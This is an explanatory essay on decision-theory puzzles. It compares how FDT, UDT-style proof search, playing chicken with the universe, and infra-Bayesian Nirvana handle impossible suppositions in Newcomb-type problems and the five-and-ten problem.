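Leong agrees that this gives the right answer, but asks what makes a real hitchhiker one who would refuse, given that a man who dies in the desert never gets the chance to. Leong thinks using such policies is justified because a claim about how the man would respond to an input could be true even in the desert. He also prefers this approach to imagining the man in town and reasoning with a logic that tolerates contradictions, because not every agent can reason that way. The commenter's proposal and Leong's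 seem compatible to me, since the commenter explains how to work out the results of a policy and Leong explains what it means for someone to have one.

The commenter on *Deconfusing Logical Counterfactuals* who proposed the dinner problem says that replacing situations with inputs seems roughly right, but that an agent may learn what it will do from its own reasoning rather than from outside data. If you work out from your source code that you will take one box, it is unclear which input a predictor should vary. Leong answered by combining inputs with erasing, so that the agent's responses to inputs would contain everything relevant about the agent. He no longer endorses the erasure model, so he needs another answer.

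### Agents that notice something is wrong

An agent may also realise that an input is impossible and react to that. Suppose a hitchhiker knows that he never pays and believes that the driver is a perfect predictor. If he received the input for being in town, he could work out that something was wrong. Leong allows for this, saying that such an input isn't strictly impossible because the agent's model of the world could be mistaken. The hitchhiker might decide that the driver makes mistakes, that his own memory is faulty or that he is in a simulation, and he might choose differently in each case.

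His response would then show how he treats a driver he has come to doubt, and he may treat a driver he believed to be perfect differently. Leong raises the same concern about a different proposal, in which the driver predicts what the hitchhiker would do if he thought she was fallible.

The driver needn't worry about this. She wants to know whether she will get her money, and a hitchhiker who would pay out of astonishment would still pay. She therefore takes him to town, so the input was possible for him. The problem matters more if we are judging the hitchhiker. Refusing to pay might be a reasonable reaction to apparent proof that the driver makes mistakes, but a hitchhiker who would react that way never gets a lift.

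A hitchhiker could resolve to pay if and only if he couldn't possibly be in town. If the driver predicts perfectly, he can't be in town if and only if he would refuse to pay there. He has therefore resolved to pay if and only if he would refuse, and no algorithm can do that. A program written to follow the resolution would have to make a mistake, stop without deciding or run forever. The driver can still predict whether the program would have paid by the time she asks for her money, and she gives it a lift only if it would have.

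## Keeping every assumption and reasoning inside the contradiction

If we treat the full box as an input, we can say how a two-boxer would respond to it without supposing that a two-boxer ever faces one. But anyone still deciding how to respond runs into a contradiction, because they have to suppose that their decision procedure returns something it can't return. Some decision theorists make the impossible supposition anyway and restrict what they infer from it, so that not every statement follows.

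### Changing one output in a graph

FDT takes this approach. Yudkowsky and Soares represent an agent's beliefs as a graph, with arrows running from each variable to whatever depends on it. To evaluate an act, a follower of CDT changes the variable for her physical act, but a follower of FDT changes the output of her decision function. When a follower of FDT sees a full Box B, she evaluates two-boxing in four steps.

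1. Find the variable for what her function returns on the input "full".
2. Set it to "both boxes", ignoring whatever determined its real value.
3. Follow the arrows forward and recalculate. The predictor now forecasts two-boxing and leaves Box B empty.
4. Work out the payoff. Since Box B is empty, her act now depends on a different variable, which is what her function returns on the input "empty". If that is also "both boxes", she gets $1,000.

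The same steps give $1,000,000 for one-boxing, so she takes only Box B. Yudkowsky and Soares calculate the payoffs for a predictor that is right 99% of the time. If *q* is the probability that she would take both boxes if she saw that Box B was empty, one-boxing averages $990,000 + $10*q* and two-boxing averages $10,010 + $990*q*. With a perfect predictor, the averages become $1,000,000 and $1,000*q*, and she never has to divide by zero.

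She uses the full box only to pick which output to change, and doesn't hold it fixed. So Observation is false in the world she imagines for two-boxing, just as if she had erased it. The remaining contradiction is mathematical, between the output she supposes and the one her function's definition implies. It causes no problem because she only calculates forward from the changed output and never asks how her function could have returned it.

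This works only if the graph's arrows are right. Yudkowsky and Soares would have liked a general method for supposing any mathematical sentence true and working out how probable everything else would then be. They don't know how to define one, so they assume the agent already has a suitable graph. The computer scientist Judea Pearl has explained how to infer causal arrows from observation and experiment, but nobody has done the same for arrows that start from a mathematical fact. Yudkowsky and Soares say this may be the largest open problem for FDT.

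Yudkowsky and Soares point out that mathematicians reason comfortably about what would follow if the twin prime conjecture were false, even though its falsehood may well be a contradiction. The comparison is weaker when you are facing a full box, because mathematicians don't know whether the conjecture is true, whereas you can work out in a few lines that you will take one box. Yudkowsky and Soares also say that a follower of FDT only has to handle suppositions about how a predictor's forecast would change if her function had a different output, not every impossible supposition. This is more convincing, because people often manage such reasoning when they know that someone is predicting them.

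### Whether the supposition has to be impossible

In *On Functional Decision Theory*, Schwarz raises three worries about impossible suppositions. The first is again the principle of explosion. Mathematicians suppose impossible things, such as that there is a largest prime, but they then accept whatever follows. By that standard, if FDT recommended two-boxing, Box B would be empty and would also contain a million dollars and a round square. The graph avoids this by allowing only some inferences, so we need a reason to trust its arrows.

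Schwarz's second worry is about probability. Someone who supposes that her function has a different output presumably remains certain of basic arithmetic, which implies that the supposition is false. Her probabilities then break the rule that whatever follows from a certainty is also certain. Yudkowsky and Soares claim that a theorem by the philosopher James M. Joyce, which helps to justify maximising expected utility, also applies to FDT. Schwarz doubts this because the theorem assumes that probabilities obey the usual rules.

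The third worry is that supposing FDT gives a different answer to one problem may also change its answers to other problems. FDT could then recommend an act in one problem because a different act would be useful in another.

Schwarz wonders why the supposition has to be impossible. You could instead suppose that you are the kind of agent who takes both boxes in this problem. Such agents exist, or could exist, so there is nothing mathematically wrong with supposing that you are one. They may not follow FDT, but he doesn't see why that matters. He notes that Yudkowsky and Soares hold fixed that the agent follows FDT but don't say why.

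The two suppositions can lead to different choices. In an example Schwarz calls Procreation, a man knows that having children would make him miserable. He has reason to believe that his father faced the same choice and followed FDT. If FDT recommended having no children, the man would probably never have been born, and he would rather exist miserably than not exist. So FDT recommends having children. If he supposed only that he himself was the kind of person who remains childless, his father's choice wouldn't change, and he could avoid the misery.

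Yudkowsky and Soares consider a similar proposal, in which an agent asks what would happen if she used a different decision function. They reply that this doesn't avoid the difficulty. The predictor forecasts the output of her actual function, so to keep the forecast accurate, she must make another impossible supposition, that the predictor treats her actual function as if it behaved like the different one.

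Their reply overlooks a possibility when the predictor has examined you. If you had used a different function all along, the predictor would have examined that one and forecast correctly, with no impossibility. Leong's raw counterfactuals work this way, since he replaces the function everywhere.

The reply is stronger when nobody has examined you. Suppose a stranger on the other side of the universe happens to run the same function as you. If yours had been different, theirs would have stayed the same. We could replace both functions, but we would first need to decide that the stranger's choice is linked to yours in the relevant way. Leong's approach therefore requires knowing which processes are linked, as FDT does.

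Schwarz's alternative also doesn't remove the conflict between the four statements. An agent can be the kind who takes both boxes on seeing the million, but not while Observation, the Rule and Accuracy are all true, so we would still have to give one of them up. Schwarz himself would keep the assumption that the money is in the box and take both boxes.

### The five-and-ten problem

In another approach, the agent proves what would follow from each act instead of using a graph. *UDT with Known Search Order* (Benson-Tilsen, 2014) describes one such model, by Vladimir Slepnev. The agent is a program with access to its own code and the code of the world. It uses Peano arithmetic, a standard set of axioms for the whole numbers, to look for proofs of sentences such as "if I take this act, I get 5". Once it has found such a proof for every act, it takes the act with the highest payoff.

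The trouble is that, in ordinary logic, an "if" sentence is true whenever its "if" part is false. Suppose the agent must choose between a $5 note and a $10 note, and will take the $5. Then "if I take the $10, I get nothing" and "if I take the $10, I get a million" are both true. These sentences are called spurious counterfactuals, meaning that they are true only because the agent won't take the $10.

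An agent can take the $5 because of a spurious counterfactual. The argument begins by supposing there is a proof that the agent takes the $5.

1. Then there is also a proof that it doesn't take the $10, since it can take only one note.
2. So there is a proof of "if the agent takes the $10, it gets nothing", because the "if" part is provably false.
3. The agent finds this proof before it finds the proof that taking the $10 would get it $10, and stops looking. It also finds the ordinary proof that taking the $5 gets it $5.
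4. Since $5 is more than nothing, the agent takes the $5.

We have shown only that the agent takes the $5 if there is a proof that it does. But by Löb's theorem, if Peano arithmetic proves that a sentence is true if provable, then it also proves the sentence. So if the whole argument can be carried out in Peano arithmetic, there is a proof that the agent takes the $5. Assuming that Peano arithmetic proves only truths, the agent does take it.

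The third step requires the agent to know a lot about the order in which it searches for proofs. It has to know that it would find the proof that the $10 is worth nothing before any proof that the $10 is worth something else.

Seeing that Box B is full makes it much easier for an agent to reason badly. If it takes Observation, the Rule and Accuracy as premises, it can prove that it won't take both boxes, without using Löb's theorem. From that it can prove that two-boxing would pay any amount at all. If it first found a proof that two-boxing pays nothing, it would take one box, but for a bad reason. It would take both if it first found a proof that two-boxing pays $5 million, and a perfect predictor would therefore have left Box B empty.

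### Playing chicken with the universe

Vladimir Nesov suggested a fix in which the agent first checks whether it can prove that it won't take some act. If it can, it takes that act immediately. This would make the proven statement false, so if Peano arithmetic proves only truths, no such proof exists and the agent never has to act on the rule.

The rule blocks the argument for taking the $5. If the agent found a proof that it wouldn't take the $10, it would take the $10 at once instead of comparing payoffs. People call this "playing chicken with the universe", after the game in which two drivers speed towards each other and the first to swerve loses.

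Benson-Tilsen proves that something very like this rule is necessary for a simple class of agents. These agents have a finite number of acts, and their payoffs depend only on the act taken. For each act, the agent goes through the possible payoffs in a fixed order and asks an oracle whether the act provably leads to that payoff. It records the first payoff for which the answer is yes.

The agent always records either the true payoff or the first one on its list. If it could prove a false payoff for an act, it could also prove that it won't take the act. It could then prove every payoff for that act, so it would record the first one on its list.

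Suppose the possible payoffs are 0, 5 and 10. An agent that first tries 0 for the $10 note and 5 for the $5 note will take the $5. Benson-Tilsen shows that the only search strategy that guarantees the best act, whatever the real payoffs are, is to try the highest possible payoff first for every act, or a made-up payoff higher than any real one. Starting with the made-up payoff has the same effect as playing chicken, because if the agent could prove that it won't take an act, it would assign that payoff to one such act and take it.

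This doesn't show that every agent must play chicken, since the proof is about agents that have an oracle and know their own search order. Benson-Tilsen isn't entirely happy with the rule, because the agent seems to be sabotaging its own self-knowledge. It is unclear whether an agent that could edit its own code would keep the rule. The rule is also hard to adapt to agents that reason with probabilities. The obvious version has the agent take any act that has probability zero, but in one framework this may only raise the act's probability to an infinitely small value.

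Playing chicken can backfire. If the agent's premises include the fact that Box B is full, it can prove that it won't take both boxes, so the rule makes it take both. A perfect predictor foresees this and leaves Box B empty, so the agent gets at most $1,000.

To avoid this, the agent should start from premises that describe how the predictor works and the agent's own code, but not what the agent sees. It can then treat "full" as an input, as in UDT, and prove that returning "Box B alone" for this input leads to $1,000,000 and that returning "both boxes" leads to at most $1,000. So playing chicken helps with the transparent problem only if the agent has already left Observation out of its premises.

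### Short proofs that mislead

An agent might be able to tell genuine counterfactuals from spurious ones by the length of their proofs. Scott Garrabrant conjectured, roughly, that Q would be true if P were, provided that "if P, then Q" has a short proof and "if P, then not Q" has only a much longer one or none. The forum post *A Counterexample to an Informal Conjecture on Proof Length and Logical Counterfactuals* describes a program for which the conjecture gives the wrong answer.

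The program chooses between act 1 and act 2. Act 2 pays 5. Act 1 pays 10 if Peano arithmetic is consistent, meaning that it doesn't prove a contradiction, and 0 if it isn't. The program takes act 1 only if it finds a proof that act 1 would pay 10. There is no such proof, so it takes act 2. Since almost everyone believes that Peano arithmetic is consistent, it seems clear that act 1 would have paid 10. Yet Peano arithmetic proves that if the program takes act 1, it gets 0.

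1. Suppose that the program takes act 1 and that Peano arithmetic is consistent.
2. The program takes act 1 only if its search succeeds, so Peano arithmetic proves that act 1 pays 10.
3. Peano arithmetic can also check that the search succeeded, so it proves that the program takes act 1. It therefore proves that the program gets 10.
4. The program gets 10 from act 1 only if Peano arithmetic is consistent, so Peano arithmetic proves its own consistency.
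5. By Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, a consistent system of this kind can't prove its own consistency. This contradicts the supposition.
6. So if the program takes act 1, Peano arithmetic is inconsistent and the program gets 0.

According to the post, the problem is the second step, where we reason backwards from the act to the successful search that must have caused it. This is valid logic, but it isn't how we usually imagine doing something different. When you wonder what would happen if you opened an umbrella, you don't conclude that it must already be raining.

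In another version, the program searches only for proofs up to a certain length. Peano arithmetic then has a short proof that act 1 would yield 0 and a proof longer than the limit that it would yield 10. If we trusted the shorter proof, we would wrongly conclude that act 1 would yield 0.

FDT avoids the backwards step because an agent following it ignores whatever determined her function's real output and only calculates forward. But she can do this only because she starts with a graph that distinguishes forward from backward, and the proof-based approach was supposed to work without such a graph.

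### Whether these devices only imitate forgetting

Leong describes playing chicken as "paraconsistent in spirit" because it limits what an agent can infer from an inconsistent supposition, though it doesn't use a special logic. In *Deconfusing Logical Counterfactuals*, he calls such methods tricks for acting as though we had forgotten something when we haven't.

His own solution to the five-and-ten problem is to forget everything about yourself except that you take the $5 with some probability *p* and the $10 otherwise. You can then compare every value of *p* and see that *p* = 0 is best. He sees no harm in this, since you don't need to know that you maximise utility to compare $5 with $10.

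Leong is right that playing chicken has a similar effect to forgetting how one decides, since in both cases the agent can't prove which act it will take. But an agent that plays chicken still knows its own code, which could help it recognise a copy of itself inside a predictor. Benson-Tilsen notes that in simple problems we could get the right payoffs by comparing different policies instead of having the agent reason about itself. He avoids this because he wants to understand agents that can recognise their copies by logical deduction.

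A commenter on Leong's post thinks there is no pretence involved, because the agent really would act differently if it proved what it was going to do, which is why it never proves this. Leong replies that the agent is still implicitly reasoning about inconsistent acts, so we have to worry about spurious counterfactuals.

The counterexample on proof length gives Leong some support. Peano arithmetic can't prove that the program won't take act 1, yet it still proves that act 1 would yield 0. So keeping an agent from working out its own act doesn't ensure that its counterfactuals are sensible. Leong's method of replacing the program does better, because a program that simply takes act 1, without searching for a proof, gets 10.

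Replacing the program doesn't make playing chicken redundant, though, because Leong would still have to say which parts of the world to change along with the program. An agent that knows its own code can try to work this out.

### Sending contradictions to Nirvana

A different approach is to leave the contradictory cases in the calculation but give them payoffs that stop them from affecting the choice. A device called Nirvana does this in infra-Bayesianism, a theory of learning and decision-making that Vanessa Kosoy and a collaborator known as Diffractor introduced in 2020. The theory is meant for agents whose world is too complicated for them to model completely. Where such an agent can't assign probabilities, it considers a set of possible environments and chooses the policy with the best expected payoff in the worst of them.

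A predictor is difficult to include in such a set because its behaviour depends on the agent's policy. Kosoy and Diffractor therefore use one environment for each possible prediction. Each environment fixes its prediction in advance, but the agent can still take any action. If its action contradicts the prediction, the agent goes to Nirvana, where its reward is infinite.

The agent judges each policy by its worst case, so assigning an infinite reward to a contradiction doesn't affect a policy's value if another case has a finite reward. The opaque problem gives this table.

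| What you take | The predictor expected Box B alone | The predictor expected both boxes | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Box B alone | $1,000,000 | Infinite | $1,000,000 |
| Both boxes | Infinite | $1,000 | $1,000 |

The two cases where the prediction is wrong don't affect the choice, so the agent compares $1,000,000 with $1,000 and takes one box. An agent that judged policies by their best case could get the same result by treating contradictions as infinitely bad.

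The device fails in the transparent problem if the predictor is perfect. To keep the table small, suppose you would take both boxes if Box B were empty, and the predictor expects this. The only open question is what you would take if you saw that Box B was full.

| What you would take from a full Box B | The predictor expected Box B alone, so Box B is full | The predictor expected both boxes, so Box B is empty | Worst case |
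|---|---|---|---|
| Box B alone | $1,000,000 | $1,000 | $1,000 |
| Both boxes | Infinite | $1,000 | $1,000 |

The problem is in the third column. Suppose you are a one-boxer, but the predictor wrongly expected you to take both boxes if you saw Box B full. It left Box B empty, so you never see it full and never contradict the prediction. You therefore don't go to Nirvana, and the $1,000 counts as a real possibility. Both policies now have the same worst case, so the agent has no reason to prefer one-boxing.

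Including policies of taking only Box B when it is empty doesn't help. Their worst case is $0, because the predictor might leave Box B empty and correctly predict that the agent will leave the $1,000 behind.

The usual repair is to add a small probability *e* that Box B is full when it should be empty, or empty when it should be full. If the predictor expected a one-boxer to take both boxes, the one-boxer now has some chance of seeing a full box and proving the prediction wrong. Even a tiny chance of an infinite reward has infinite expected value, so we can rule out this case too.

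| What you would take from a full Box B | The predictor expected Box B alone | The predictor expected both boxes | Worst case if *e* is 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Box B alone | $1,000,000 − $999,000*e* | Infinite | $990,010 |
| Both boxes | Infinite | $1,000 + $1,000,000*e* | $11,000 |

The finite entries are the same averages as for any predictor with this error rate, and the average for one-boxing is much higher. Unlike EDT, this method recommends one-boxing at every small error rate above zero. It stops doing so only when the predictor is perfect.

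The condition that fails is pseudocausality, which requires that what happens to you doesn't depend on what you would do in circumstances that have no chance of arising under your policy. A two-boxer facing a perfect predictor gets an empty box because of how they would respond to a full one, which they have no chance of seeing.

One objection is that Nirvana adds nothing, since we could cross out the wrong predictions by hand. Kosoy answers that a more general version of the theory can exclude them without an infinite reward. She adds that the purpose is to describe agents that learn. An ordinary learning agent can fail to find the best policy when it repeatedly faces problems with predictors, but an infra-Bayesian agent will eventually find it if the problems satisfy pseudocausality.

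Kosoy is inclined to think we shouldn't expect agents to succeed when this condition fails. To learn, an agent must give up a hypothesis when it sees something the hypothesis rules out. On this view, two-boxers who saw the million should stop believing the predictor was perfect, so it makes little sense to hold them to a plan based on that belief. She adds that a later theory, infra-Bayesian physicalism, would recommend one-boxing in a simple repeated version of the transparent problem.

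Her argument is reasonable for a two-boxer, who would have to revise their beliefs on seeing a full box. But a one-boxer always sees a full box, as they would expect with a perfect predictor. They have no hypothesis to give up, and the original method still gives them no reason to prefer the policy that gets them the million.
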